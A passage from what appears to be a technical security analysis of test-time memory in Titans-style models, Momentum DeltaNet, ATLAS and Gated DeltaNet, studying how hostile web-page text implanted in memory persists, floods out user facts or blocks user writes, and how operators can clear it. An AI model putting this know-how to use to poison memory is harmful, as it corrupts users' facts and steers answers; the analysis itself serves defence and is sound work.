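The same group's later results are less favourable for exact details. In *Memory Caching*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on 16,000-token sequences and tested whether the memory module could retrieve a long random identifier. Accuracy was 74.2% at 4,000 tokens and 21.2% at 16,000. The loss could come from decay or from interference between associations, so the gate may not be responsible.

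### What forgetting is worth

A developer could prevent gate-driven floods by removing the gate, but doing so lowered long-context accuracy by about seven points in the Titans ablation, which removed one component at a time. Forgetting helps the model recall more from long texts because it makes room in a memory of fixed size.

The ablated model would also be worse at removing an attacker's content, because with f fixed at 0 an implant lasts until later text overwrites it. The user's facts would still be vulnerable to collisions, so a long enough flood could damage them even without a gate.

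Capping f is a possible compromise. With f limited to 0.01, a 30-token flood leaves 74% of older content instead of 4.2%, and the attacker needs about 315 tokens to reach 4.2%. But the cap also limits how quickly the gate can remove an implant, and would leave more old content in memory after a legitimate change of subject. The ablation compares only a learned gate with no gate, so it doesn't show how much of the seven-point gain a capped gate would keep. Independent evidence is also lacking, because Di Nepi and colleagues removed the memory, the attention-only parts and the fixed learned vectors in turn, but did not test the model without decay.

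### What an operator can do when hostile text ends

The gates respond to the text, but the operator's software often knows where a fetched page begins and ends, so it can act there without relying on a gate to detect the change. It might empty the buffer, restore a copy of the memory saved before the page, or start again from M₀.

The table below follows one hostile token with m = 0.9 and r = 0.98. Each figure is the implant's size 50 tokens after its first write, as a multiple of that write's size. The operator acts immediately after the hostile token in the middle column and five tokens later in the next column.

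| Action | Acting at once | Acting five tokens late | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.40 | 4.40 | Nothing |
| Empty S | 0.36 | 1.78 | The unfinished part of recent writes |
| Restore a saved M, leave S as it is | 4.04 | 2.62 | What M stored since the copy |
| Restore saved copies of M and S | 0 | 0 | Everything written since the copies |
| Start from M₀ with an empty S | 0 | 0 | Everything written in the session |

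Emptying the buffer is the easiest step, since the software only has to force m to 0 for the first trusted token. Doing this at once reduces both the implant and any legitimate fact from the same moment twelvefold. How much of the user's own text this affects depends on the length of the page. A write from just before the page still has 35% of its buffered part left after ten tokens, and half a percent after 50. After a page of 50 tokens or more, emptying the buffer therefore removes almost none of the user's earlier text, and the loss falls on the last few dozen tokens of the page.

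Clearing the buffer also does little against a long page. A hostile token 50 tokens before the end already has a weight of 4.40 in M, and almost none of it remains in the buffer. For text of that length, the operator needs to replace M.

The third row shows what happens if an operator saves the memory matrix M but not the buffer, an easy mistake because the buffer never produces an answer directly. Restoring M immediately after the hostile token removes the implant, but it then grows back to 4.04, over 90% of what it would have reached without intervention. With no decay, exactly 90% would return.

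Restoring both stores removes the implant completely if the copies predate all of the hostile text. A copy of M and S takes only about 4 megabytes per layer if each is a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, stored at two bytes per number. The larger drawback is that restoring them also erases what the user wanted from the page. The model could write a summary before the rollback and read it afterwards, but the hostile text may have influenced the summary.

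Resetting the memory to M₀ needs no saved copy and protects against unnoticed hostile text from earlier in the session. It also discards the user's instructions, which the software would have to supply again. Operators should reset to M₀ rather than to zeros, because a network memory may be unable to learn if its weights start at zero.

These actions must cover every layer, since each layer has its own M and S. They also don't affect attention. The memory-as-a-gate and memory-as-a-layer designs in Titans use attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. If the hostile page is still inside that window, attention can mix its content into the vectors that later layers write to memory, and the restored memory starts to absorb it again. The software would have to remove the page from the window too. In the memory-as-a-context design, starting a new segment at the border would be enough.

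### Systems that already reset or copy their memory

Several systems reset or copy test-time memory for reasons other than security. Waide and Lieck, for example, start every episode with fresh memory.

TNT resets its local memories on a schedule so that it can process different parts of a sequence in parallel, while its global memory carries information across resets. When Li and colleagues removed the global memory, perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 21.04 to 25.60, and accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 40.6% to 35.5%. Their plain Titans model, which never resets, scored 23.53 and 38.8%. This is the closest available estimate of how much frequent returns to M₀ reduce performance, although resetting only after untrusted pages would reduce it less than resetting every few thousand tokens.

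TNT, which combines a global and a local memory, did better than plain Titans even though its local memory is reset. An operator could adapt this design by letting only trusted text write to the global memory and resetting the local memory whenever a fetched page ends. In TNT, all text writes to the global memory, so this would be a new design and would need its own training.

*Memory Caching* comes closest to saved copies. It divides the text into segments, 256 tokens long in the default language-modelling setup, and saves the memory's state at the end of each. To answer a query, it reads the current memory and the saved copies and adds up the results, weighting them by how closely the current token resembles each segment. In the test with a number hidden in 16,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of the Titans memory from 75.4% to 88.2%. Reading takes more computation as the number of copies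 grows, so a lighter version reads only the few most relevant ones.

A saved copy no longer decays, so a flood cannot erase a user's fact that an earlier copy holds, but an implant in a saved copy persists too. With r at 0.98, the running memory would keep 0.6% of a settled implant after one more 256-token segment, while the copy would keep all of it and return it whenever a later question resembled the hostile segment.

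Copies of the memory give the operator a rough record of which text produced which content, which a single running memory lacks. How useful that record is depends on how each segment starts. *Memory Caching* considers two options and reports that each has advantages. If every segment starts from an independent initial state, deleting the copy made from a hostile page removes that page's direct writes. If each segment continues from the last, every later copy also contains the implant, so the operator must discard the hostile page's copy and all the copies after it. The paper uses its copies for recall and doesn't propose either kind of deletion.

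The only reset found that was written explicitly for a change of session is in a hobby project, *Gemma3MoOLET / otitans_memory.py*, which adds a recurrent memory matrix to Google's Gemma models. The project includes a function that wipes the matrix for a new session, but only when other code calls it. The project also registers the matrix as a PyTorch buffer, which PyTorch saves with the model's weights by default. Saving the model after a session without calling the function would therefore also save whatever that session had written to the matrix.

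## Decision Titan: measured gate values and a test without momentum

The Titans examples used illustrative gate values because Behrouz and colleagues didn't publish the values their trained gates produce. Waide and Lieck published some for Decision Titan, a model that chooses actions. They trained it on a task that needs long memory and plotted the gate values at every step. They also trained a version without momentum.

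Decision Titan learns by offline reinforcement learning, which means it trains on recordings of another agent's behaviour without acting itself. It processes a recording much as a language model processes text, with three tokens for each time step: the reward still to come, what the agent observed, and what it did. Waide and Lieck believed they were the first to apply test-time training to reinforcement learning, although *DRDT3* had already used test-time training layers to model recorded trajectories.

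### A task that attention cannot solve

In the X-Maze task, the agent receives a list of instructions, waits, and must then repeat the list in order. It doesn't move through a maze. The list has nine instructions, and there are ten possible instructions. The agent loses a point for each wrong instruction and each time it acts during the wait, so a perfect score is 0. In the gate experiments, the waits in the training data lasted 46 to 50 or 96 to 100 steps.

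Attention in this model covers only five time steps, so by the end of the wait the list is far out of reach and the answer has to come from the memory. A simpler test with one instruction, two options and a five-step wait confirmed this. A model with the same attention span but no memory did no better than guessing, while Decision Titan scored perfectly. These scores are clearer evidence that test-time writes can change behaviour than the almost flat results Di Nepi and colleagues got when they froze everything except the memory. In Decision Titan, the rest of the model learned to use the memory during training.

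The memory is a two-layer network inside a three-layer model, in the memory-as-a-layer arrangement. It updates once per chunk of 21 tokens: 15 from five time steps and six that are fixed learned vectors. Four copies of the memory network, called heads, run side by side, each with its own gates. Waide and Lieck trained five runs with momentum and five without at each of the two waits, 20 in all.

### One head holds on to past surprise

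| Wait in training | Successful runs with momentum | Successful runs without momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 46 to 50 steps | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 96 to 100 steps | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In every successful run with momentum, exactly one of the four heads held the momentum factor m near 0.95 for the whole episode. No head did so in the failed runs. Waide and Lieck expected a successful model to keep its forget fraction f close to zero, but f stayed near 0.3 in the 100-step run they describe.

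The difference at the shorter wait is unlikely to be luck. If momentum made no difference, all five successes among the ten runs would fall on the momentum side once in 252 times. At the longer wait, two of the ten runs succeeded, and both would fall on the momentum side 22% of the time, so that result adds little evidence by itself. Success at the longer wait also depended on how the model encodes positions. The gate experiments used position signals that restart in every chunk. In a related test with momentum, all five runs succeeded when the signals also numbered the chunks.

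Waide and Lieck attribute the benefit to how the model trains. No training gradient passes from one chunk to an earlier one, so training can't trace a wrong answer back to an instruction that the memory failed to store. The model has to come across a usable trace of the instruction by chance, and momentum keeps such traces large for longer. More heads give the model more chances to find one. With waits of 11 to 15 steps, models with one head reached their first perfect score after 57% of their training on average, and models with four heads after 35%.

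Momentum therefore makes the solution easier to find, but the model can learn the task without it. Waide and Lieck extended training without momentum from 5,000 to 6,000 batches at the shorter wait and got two successful runs, both with a learned forget fraction near 0.05. So the 0% in the table is partly a result of when training stopped. On text, removing momentum lowered Titans' long-context accuracy by about five and a half points. The effect in X-Maze looks far larger, but an X-Maze run either learns the task or stays near chance, so a modest handicap can appear as complete failure.

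The steady m also differs from the behaviour Behrouz and colleagues intended, in which the gate falls towards 0 when the context changes. A gate learns to do this only if it helps during training. In X-Maze the context changes when the instructions stop and the wait begins, and the successful head kept m high there because the task rewards carrying the instructions across that change.

### What 21 updates leave behind

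With a 100-step wait, a write from the first chunk has to last through 21 updates before the model needs it. Waide and Lieck apply the forgetting gate f once per update, so at f = 0.3, decay alone would leave 0.7^21, or 0.056%, of the write. They conclude that the model could hardly rebuild an instruction from so little, and that momentum must be carrying the instruction.

The carried-influence formula gives the amount. The table assumes that m stays at 0.95, retention r stays at 0.7, and later chunks write to unrelated parts of the memory.

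| Updates after the write | In M, decay alone | In the buffer S | In M, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| 21 | 0.0006 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| 40 | less than 0.000001 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The write peaks at about 2.5 times its original size after five updates. After 21 updates it is still larger than when the layer first applied it, and about 2,300 times as large as decay alone would leave it. After the first few updates, the memory holds nearly four times as much of the write as the buffer does, and both amounts shrink by 5% per update. The write then halves every 13.5 updates, or about 67 time steps, whereas with decay alone it would halve every two updates.

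Whichever of m and r is closer to 1 therefore determines how long a write lasts. The formula is symmetrical, so m = 0.95 with r = 0.7 gives the same carried influence as m = 0.7 with r = 0.95. The runs without momentum fit this pattern, because their f of about 0.05 means an r of about 0.95. Successful models had one gate near this value with or without momentum, but with momentum it controlled the buffer instead of the memory itself.

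*On Memory* (2025), which compares memory designs for models that predict video frames, argues from the update rule that very surprising items leave persistent traces in a Titans memory regardless of their age. That claim is too strong for these gate values, since the trace is below its original size after 27 updates and keeps shrinking. But an item's age matters much less than a forget fraction of 0.3 suggests.

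### An implant under the same gates

Nobody attacked Decision Titan, so the following is inferred from the update rule and the measured gates. Suppose a hostile passage fills one chunk and the gates behave as in the 100-step run. After 20 updates, the implant would still be larger than when it was written, but an operator who logged only f would see the memory losing 30% at each update and might assume that the implant had vanished.

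Raising f further helps surprisingly little while m stays high. The table gives the implant's size 21 updates after the write.

| Forget fraction at every update | Without momentum | With m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 7.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.0006 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.000001 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | effectively 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |

Even a memory that erases itself completely at every update would still hold a third of the implant. Lowering m works much better. With f left at 0.3, reducing m from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the implant from 1.29 to 0.07.

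The high forget fraction helps once the momentum buffer is empty. If the operator empties the buffer just after the fifth update, when the implant is near its peak, decay reduces the implant to less than 1% of its original size by update 21. In the models without momentum, which have no buffer to empty, a third of the implant would remain at update 21. A layer with strong momentum and strong forgetting could therefore be easier to clean than a layer with neither, if the operator knows when the hostile text ended.

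Only one head kept m high, so anyone monitoring the gates would have to check each head separately. If m were 0.5 in the other three heads (an assumed value), the average would be about 0.61. A buffer with that average m would halve every 1.4 updates, but the buffer in the high-m head takes 13.5 updates to halve.

An implant also needs a later input that retrieves it. In X-Maze, recall was perfect when each instruction came with an identifying number and the repeat signal gave the same number. When the model received only one signal to start repeating, it lost an average of 5.6 to 5.8 points out of ten, while guessing would lose nine. These tests had waits of at most ten steps, which left little time for the content to fade, so the model's problem was finding the right content. An attacker would probably do best to tie an implant to a name or topic that the user is likely to mention later.

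The size of a stored write also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Waide and Lieck found that some models failed at waits much shorter than those they had trained on, and suggest that momentum had not yet made the stored signal strong enough to recognize. The gate values from the 100-step run don't support this explanation. After a five-step wait and a list of ten, the model recalls each instruction three updates after writing it, when the carried influence is 2.30. After a 100-step wait, it recalls each instruction 22 updates after writing it, when the influence is 1.23, so the signal should be almost twice as strong at the short wait. Perhaps the rest of the model had learned to read instructions only at the strength, or against the background of other writes, that it met in training. If so, an implant might have less effect immediately after the hostile text than it does later, even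 though more of it is in the memory at first.

### Why recall fails at longer waits

With the best position signals, models trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps could still repeat the list perfectly after waits of up to 175 steps, but performance fell beyond that. To test whether decay was the cause, Waide and Lieck compared the two successful runs without momentum with the five that had it, all trained at the shorter wait. The runs without momentum forgot much less at each update, so they should have held up over longer waits if decay were the cause, but performance fell at the same rate in both groups.

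Decision Titan concludes that the forgetting gate is not the limiting factor and that the stored instructions are most likely lost through catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old. Every chunk changes the memory's weights slightly, even when it contains nothing worth storing, and these small changes gradually corrupt the stored instructions.

The comparison doesn't exclude decay, however. With m at 0.95 and r at 0.7, a write shrinks by about 5% per update once past its peak, nearly the same rate as without momentum and with r at 0.95. Lengthening the wait from 50 steps to 100 adds ten updates, over which the stored write falls to 61% of its size with momentum and to 60% without. Although the runs differed in f, old writes faded at nearly the same rate in both, so decay alone would also produce the matching curves.

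Corruption is still plausible. Waide and Lieck point to ELMUR, another memory for decision-making models, which overwrites only its least recently used slot after each chunk. Its developers reported recall over a million steps in a similar task. This evidence is indirect, because ELMUR differs from Decision Titan in many other ways and nobody has compared the two directly.

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It isolated the effect of one update in models that learn from text they have just generated. It ran two copies of the same weights and attention cache on the same generated chunk, then kept the resulting update in only one copy. Keeping the update could improve the model's fit to that chunk while worsening its predictions on the next real passage. This shows that a single write can harm predictions on unrelated input, but the models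 and the text are very different from those in X-Maze.

The same pairing would work for testing hostile text. A tester could save M and S, let two copies of the model read a web page, restore the saved state in one copy, and ask both the same questions. Any difference in the answers would come from how reading the page had changed M and S. In X-Maze, a tester could separate corruption from fading by setting the write strength to zero during the extra waiting steps. If recall then lasted longer, the later writes were corrupting the memory.

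If decay limits how long memory lasts, an implant fades at a rate the gates set, even if later text writes almost nothing. If corruption is the limit, the implant and the user's facts both last until enough later text has disturbed them. An attacker could then gradually corrupt those facts with a long passage that never raises f. A memory that changes only a small part of itself at each write, as ELMUR's does, would protect both the facts and the implant.

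### How far the gate values carry over

X-Maze is much simpler than text. Almost nothing happens during the wait, so the gates receive nearly the same input at every step, and a head can do well by holding m constant. A web page gives the gates varied input that an attacker has chosen. The training examples also came from a perfect, hand-written policy and always required the model to remember the beginning of the episode. Ordinary text requires such long recall only occasionally, so a gate trained on it might settle at a lower m. Waide and Lieck suggest something similar for forgetting, since models trained on short waits gain little from keeping f low.

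The numbers are approximate. The value of 0.3 for f comes from one run and the value of 0.05 from two, one of which had not finished learning the task. Small changes in m have a large effect over 21 updates. If m were 0.9 instead of 0.95, the carried influence at the end would be 0.49 instead of 1.29. As in Titans, the formula describes only the network's weights, not its answers.

Waide and Lieck tested only memory as a layer, one of the three Titans arrangements, using an unofficial implementation and a model whose internal vectors have 32 entries. They chose it for its simplicity and because the code did not include memory as a context. Their measurements therefore cannot show how long an implant would last under memory as a context, which has a write-back loop.

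## Momentum DeltaNet and ATLAS: two other ways of carrying past surprise

The memory in Momentum DeltaNet is a matrix, so its answers are proportional to what M contains, unlike those of a network memory. Huang and colleagues update the buffer S and the memory M at each token with two lines:

S_t = m_t S_{t−1} + η_t × gradient

M_t = r_t M_{t−1} − β_t S_t

The layer applies decay first and computes the gradient from the decayed memory, so the recall error is r M k − v.

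Momentum DeltaNet splits the write strength into two gates, η, which scales each new gradient as it enters the buffer, and β, which scales the whole buffer as it enters the memory M. In Titans, the write strength at the hostile token scales the hostile gradient once, before it enters the buffer. In Momentum DeltaNet, the β of every later token also affects how much of the old surprise reaches M. If β is near 0 on the user's tokens, almost none of the hostile gradient reaches M during those tokens, while the buffer shrinks by a factor of m at each one.

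The split also allows a delayed write to M. Suppose a hostile token has η = 1 and β near 0. M hardly changes, but the buffer now holds the full gradient. If the user's next token has m = 0.9 and β = 0.1, it closes 9% of the gap between the memory's old answer and the attacker's value. An operator who inspected only M at the end of a web page could miss such a write. A Titans token with a write strength near 0 would have added almost nothing to the buffer.

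The published code returns M and S as a single saved state, so an operator is less likely to save one without the other. It also starts both from zero by default, so a reset loses no learned starting memory.

### A fresh gradient at every token

Huang and colleagues object that the chunked updates in Titans, which they call blockwise, weaken the dependence between tokens in the same block and create a mismatch between training and use, because a model in use generates one token at a time. Earlier experiments they cite got the best results with blocks of a single token, but training that way was too slow for large models.

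Their algorithm processes chunks of tokens in parallel and gives the same result as a token-by-token calculation. It relies on the memory M being a matrix, which makes M a weighted sum of past writes. A write's weight at a later time is a sum with one term for each token since the write. Each term multiplies that token's β by the momentum factors up to it and the retentions after it. The layer computes these weights, then solves a triangular system of equations to get each token's error, including the effect of earlier tokens in the chunk. The method would not work for a network memory with nonlinear layers.

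So a correct statement that follows a hostile one in the same chunk produces a full correction, which Titans would delay until a later chunk. Generation takes almost the same time as with Gated DeltaNet, but training is slower, at about the speed of Mamba-2.

### A repeated key overshoots

Huang and colleagues treat M and S as one system and study its eigenvalues, the factors that multiply certain patterns in the system at each step. Without momentum, the usual settings give real eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the patterns simply fade. With momentum, the system is second-order and two of its eigenvalues can be complex, which makes the stored value swing back and forth around its target.

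This only affects the direction of the current key. For every direction perpendicular to it, the eigenvalues are just r and m, and the carried-influence formula c(k) applies unchanged. Along the key, with w for β × η, the eigenvalues are complex when

(r + m − r w)² < 4 r m

With r = 1 and m = 0.9, this holds for any w from about 0.003 up to a very large limit, so nearly every repeated write oscillates.

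Suppose a hostile passage repeats one key with a target value of 1, where the memory starts at 0, r is 1, m is 0.9 and w is 0.1. Over the first five repetitions, the stored value goes 0.10, 0.28, 0.51, 0.77, 1.03. The error is then almost zero, but the buffer still holds the earlier gradients, which keep raising the value. It peaks at 1.60 at the ninth repetition and falls to 0.64 at the nineteenth. The eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i, so the value completes a cycle about every 20 repetitions, and the swings shrink by 5% per repetition.

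Further repetitions bring the value back, because once it passes 1, each new gradient pulls it down. If the passage stops and the user's text has unrelated keys, nothing corrects the value, and what remains in the buffer is added to M.

| Repetitions before the passage ends | Stored value at the end | Value after long unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 3.33 |
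| 9 | 1.60 | 2.06 |
| 13 | 1.25 | −0.05 |

A single statement eventually stores exactly the value the attacker wanted. Five statements store more than three times that value, and thirteen store almost nothing, because by then the momentum buffer is pushing the stored value down. Momentum DeltaNet rescales each head's output to a standard size, so an answer of 3.33 isn't by itself stronger than an answer of 1. The larger value matters when a query retrieves a mix of the attacker's and the user's content, because the attacker's part then outweighs the user's.

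The user's corrections can overshoot too. If the memory returns the attacker's 1 and the user states the correct 0 once, the answer reaches 0 during the unrelated text that follows. If the user states the 0 twice, the answer ends up at −0.90.

A blockwise layer would do worse on the repeated key. If all nine repetitions fall in one chunk, the layer computes every gradient from the memory at the start of the chunk, so the gradients don't shrink as the value approaches 1. The value reaches 3.49 at the ninth repetition instead of 1.60, and it would end at 9 instead of 2.06 if only unrelated text followed.

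Huang and colleagues see oscillation as an advantage because it lets the memory represent patterns that simple fading can't. They compare models with and without momentum, but their experiments don't show whether the oscillation itself helps.

### What the gating limits bound

The example above breaks one of the model's constraints. Huang and colleagues require β ≤ 1 − r, so the share of the buffer added to the memory at each token can't exceed the share of the memory forgotten at that token. With r = 1, β would have to be 0. They also keep m above a floor, which is e⁻¹ (0.37) in the description of the gates, but the ablation table lists e⁻² (0.14) as the setting behind the reported results.

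Both limits are meant to keep training stable. With fixed gates, the recurrence is stable when r w is below (1 + r)(1 + m), which is 3.8 in the example. But Huang and colleagues found that training could still fail numerically below this threshold, and attribute most of these failures to eigenvalues with negative real parts, which flip the sign of the stored content at each step. The limits keep the real parts positive.

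The limit on β also has a security benefit that the paper doesn't discuss. At each token, one past gradient's contribution to M shrinks by the forget fraction f, and the buffer adds at most f × η times that gradient. The new contribution is therefore at most a weighted average of the old one and η times the gradient, so it never exceeds η times the gradient, however the later gates vary. Since η is below 2, one hostile token can move the answer for its own key by less than twice the gap between the old answer and the attacker's value. With η at 1, it can't move the answer past that value.

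Titans has no such bound. With r = 0.98, m = 0.9 and a write strength of 0.5, one Titans write peaks at 3.4 times the gap. At r = 0.98, the Momentum DeltaNet limit caps the write strength β at 0.02, which lowers the peak to 0.14 times the gap for the same m.

The limit doesn't cap carried influence, so in that last example the write still grows 6.8-fold after its token has passed. Repetition can still overshoot. With r = 0.9, β = 0.1, η = 1 and m = 0.9, the value stored under the repeated key peaks at 1.35 instead of 1.60. If the passage stops after five repetitions, the value climbs from 0.92 to 1.38 over the next six tokens, then falls to 0.08 by the fiftieth.

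Because the limit requires strong forgetting for strong writes, every heavily written passage is also a flood. Thirty tokens with β at 0.1 leave at most 4.2% of older content, as in the Titans flood. An attacker whose text makes the gates write strongly also erases the user's earlier facts, and the user's own text can erase an implant in the same way.

The floor on m makes it harder to defend the memory by emptying the buffer when the subject changes. Titans can do this at a single token, but in Momentum DeltaNet the first token after the change leaves at least 14% of the buffer, and three tokens at the floor leave about 0.25%. With the higher floor, three tokens leave 5%.

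Huang and colleagues also trained models without these limits. Without the floor on m, training diverged after 70 steps, and with a retention ceiling of 1 it failed at the first step. Without the cap on β, training succeeded and the average score on retrieval tests fell only from 26.76 to 26.40. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores might therefore remove the cap, which would also remove the bound on a single hostile write.

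### What the buffer is worth on benign text

Huang and colleagues trained models with 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the same data and compared their accuracy.

| Model | Retrieval, 400M | Retrieval, 1.3B | Common sense, 400M | Common sense, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 30.42 | 40.60 | 48.06 | 57.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 21.12 | 32.45 | 47.85 | 57.10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 22.93 | 32.80 | 48.51 | 57.44 |
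| Comba, a similar gated rule | 24.01 | 35.25 | 48.91 | 58.49 |
| Momentum DeltaNet | 26.76 | 36.14 | 49.42 | 58.82 |
| Momentum DeltaNet without momentum | 20.12 | not reported | 49.26 | not reported |

Removing momentum lowered retrieval accuracy by 6.6 points but barely changed accuracy on common-sense questions. The drop probably overstates the value of momentum, because the version without it scored below Gated DeltaNet, which has no momentum. The rest of the design may depend on the momentum buffer. The version with momentum scored 3.8 points above Gated DeltaNet on retrieval, and over half of that gain came from one of the six tasks, where accuracy rose from 14.99% to 28.07%.

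The gain from momentum almost disappears when some layers use full attention. Huang and colleagues also built hybrids in which one layer in four uses full attention, a ratio they describe as widely adopted. The Momentum DeltaNet hybrid scored 33.84 on retrieval, against 33.35 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 34.72 for the Comba hybrid. On these figures, a developer of a hybrid who worries about delayed writes could leave out momentum with little or no loss in retrieval. All the hybrids compared are small, with 400 million parameters each.

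Huang and colleagues also measured how much M changes at each token during generation. At most steps, Momentum DeltaNet's memory changed more than Gated DeltaNet's or Comba's, and they link this to its better retrieval. An operator could log the same quantity after untrusted text ends, though writes from the user's own text would also contribute to it.

### ATLAS: surprise over a window of recent tokens

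A buffer replays a gradient computed in the past, even if the memory has since learned what the gradient was meant to teach. ATLAS keeps recent tokens and computes their gradients again. In Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, the memory's loss at each token is the sum of its recall errors on the last c tokens. A gate γ between 0 and 1, which depends on the input, weights each of them. The rule is

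S_t = m_t S_{t−1} + gradient of the windowed loss

M_t = r_t M_{t−1} − w_t N(S_t)

So ATLAS keeps a momentum buffer in addition to the window. N is a few steps of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which the Muon optimizer uses to even out the size of an update across its directions. The paper writes m as θ, the symbol Titans uses for write strength. A simpler variant, OmegaNet, has the window but neither the buffer nor N. With a window of one token and no N, the ATLAS rule becomes the Titans rule.

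A hostile token produces a gradient when the layer reads it and again at each of the next c − 1 tokens, then leaves the window. If the window's other keys are unrelated, this has the same effect as repeating the hostile key c times in a row. The table below follows one hostile token whose target value is 1, using w = 0.1, r = 0.98 and, where there is a buffer, m = 0.9. It leaves out N and assumes the layer updates at every token.

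| Tokens after the hostile one | Single write | Window of 8 | Momentum | Window of 8 and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

With a window and no momentum, the stored value approaches the target without passing it, because each new gradient depends on what the memory has already learned. Writing stops after the eighth gradient, and the implant then fades at the rate set by r. It outlasts the window because the window limits how long the token can write, not how long M keeps the result. With both a window and momentum, the buffer keeps writing after the token leaves the window, and the implant grows to almost twice the target. Huang and colleagues describe the windowed scheme as truncating the historical context, which is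 true of the gradients but not of M or S.

Like Titans, ATLAS computes its gradients in chunks, which removes the self-correction. If the hostile token and its whole window fall in one chunk, all the token's gradients have the same size. With a window of 20 tokens and no momentum or decay, the stored value reaches 2.0, compared with 0.88 under token-by-token updates.

The γ gates let later tokens stop an earlier token from producing gradients, by setting its γ to 0 while it is still in the window. The user's next tokens can do this to a hostile token, and hostile tokens can do it to the user's last few tokens before the page. The effect ends when the earlier token leaves the window, and what M and S already hold stays there.

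The window is a third store that an operator has to clean, along with M and S. Suppose software restores saved copies of M and S immediately after one hostile token but leaves the token's key and value in the window. With a window of eight, w at 0.1 and no momentum or decay, the token still produces seven more gradients, and the implant reaches 52% of its target, compared with 57% if nothing is restored.

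### What normalizing the update does to an old write

Gradient size matters much less in ATLAS than in Titans. With enough steps, the Newton–Schulz iteration N turns the momentum buffer into a matrix with equal strength in every direction the buffer contains. A hostile token with a very large error therefore can't write more strongly than an ordinary one, which limits the banana-peel problem that Titans has.

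But N also amplifies what is left of old writes. Suppose every token adds a gradient of the same size in its own direction, with m = 0.9 and a window of one. Twenty tokens after the hostile one, its gradient has 12% of the strength of a fresh gradient in the buffer. Five steps of the basic iteration, each replacing a strength x with 1.5x − 0.5x³, raise this to 75%. After 30 tokens, the same steps raise 4% to 31%. For the same m, an old write thus has a much longer after-effect in ATLAS than in Titans. The real figures depend on the variant of the iteration and on how the layer scales the buffer first.

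The scaling gives hostile text another opening. The iteration needs a starting matrix of limited size, so a layer typically shrinks the whole buffer until it fits. If a hostile gradient is 100 times larger than the user's, the user's fresh gradient starts at 0.01, and five basic steps raise it only to 0.08. The hostile token wouldn't store more than its share, but it would largely block the user's writes until its part of the buffer had shrunk, which takes about 44 tokens at m = 0.9. Behrouz and colleagues note that more steps may improve memorization. More steps would also unblock the user's writes sooner, but they would amplify old hostile writes further.

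ATLAS expands keys and queries with polynomial features, which makes associations less likely to collide. With pure second-degree features, an overlap of 0.6 between the attacker's key and a query becomes 0.36, so the attacker has to match the user's likely questions more closely. Fewer collisions also help an implant survive, because later associations are less likely to interfere with it.

### Windows without a buffer

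The benign results suggest that a window can do much of what momentum does. In the ATLAS comparison at 1.3 billion parameters, Titans averaged 56.82% on common-sense questions, OmegaNet 57.23% and ATLAS 57.62%. The comparison is imperfect because OmegaNet also has polynomial features and the figures for Titans and the other baselines come from earlier papers. OmegaNet has no buffer that could continue a hostile write after the window has closed.

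Behrouz and colleagues fine-tuned ATLAS on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through very long text. At 10 million tokens, it answered over 80% of questions correctly, while the accuracy of Titans dropped. The test included no hostile text, but if a memory can hold benign facts over that distance, an implant that resembles such a fact might last as long.

*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents Falcon-3, a newer design that uses a window without a buffer or N. It averages the gradients of the last few tokens, shrinks the memory slightly and divides the step by a measure of how strongly the keys in the window point the same way. An isolated hostile token with an unrelated key writes about as much as in the "Window of 8" column above, and it stops contributing gradients when it leaves the window.

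Because of the division, repeating a key does not strengthen its write in any one step. If one key fills all eight places in the window, the eight gradients together move the memory no further than a single isolated token would. But the division applies to the whole window, so an attacker can use repetition to keep the user's text out of memory. If the hostile key fills seven places and the user's key fills the eighth, the user's write falls to a seventh of its normal strength at that step.

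## Gated DeltaNet: erasing everything at once or one association at a time

Gated DeltaNet has no momentum buffer. Yang and colleagues built it by adding a forgetting gate to the delta rule, and a single line updates the memory at each token:

M_t = r_t M_{t−1} (I − w_t k_t k_tᵀ) + w_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The gates set the retention r and the write strength w to numbers between 0 and 1, and the layer scales every key to length 1. The rule erases in two ways. Multiplying by r shrinks everything in M by the same factor. The term in brackets removes a fraction w of what M stores under the current key and does not change associations with perpendicular keys.

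Unrolling the rule shows how much of an earlier write is left. What token i wrote appears in the memory at a later token as

w_i v_i k_iᵀ × the product, over all later tokens j, of r_j (I − w_j k_j k_jᵀ)

If every later key is either identical to k_i or perpendicular to it, the surviving share is the product of the later retentions, multiplied by 1 − w for each token that repeated k_i. A later key that partly overlaps k_i removes less. At full strength, one token with an overlap of 0.6 removes 0.6², or 36%, of the answer to k_i.

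None of these factors is above 1, so a write's influence starts at 1 and never grows. In the Titans example with m = 0.9 and r = 0.98, the same write grew almost sevenfold after the hostile token had passed. Gated DeltaNet stops writing a token to memory once the token has passed, with one small exception. The layer computes each token's key and value with a short convolution that mixes in the few tokens before it, so the end of a hostile page slightly affects how the layer stores the user's first words.

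Rolling back is also simpler. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models from *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), each layer's memory has 262,144 numbers, about a megabyte at four bytes each. An operator who saves those numbers and the convolution's last few inputs has everything the layer carries forward.

### Purging an implant

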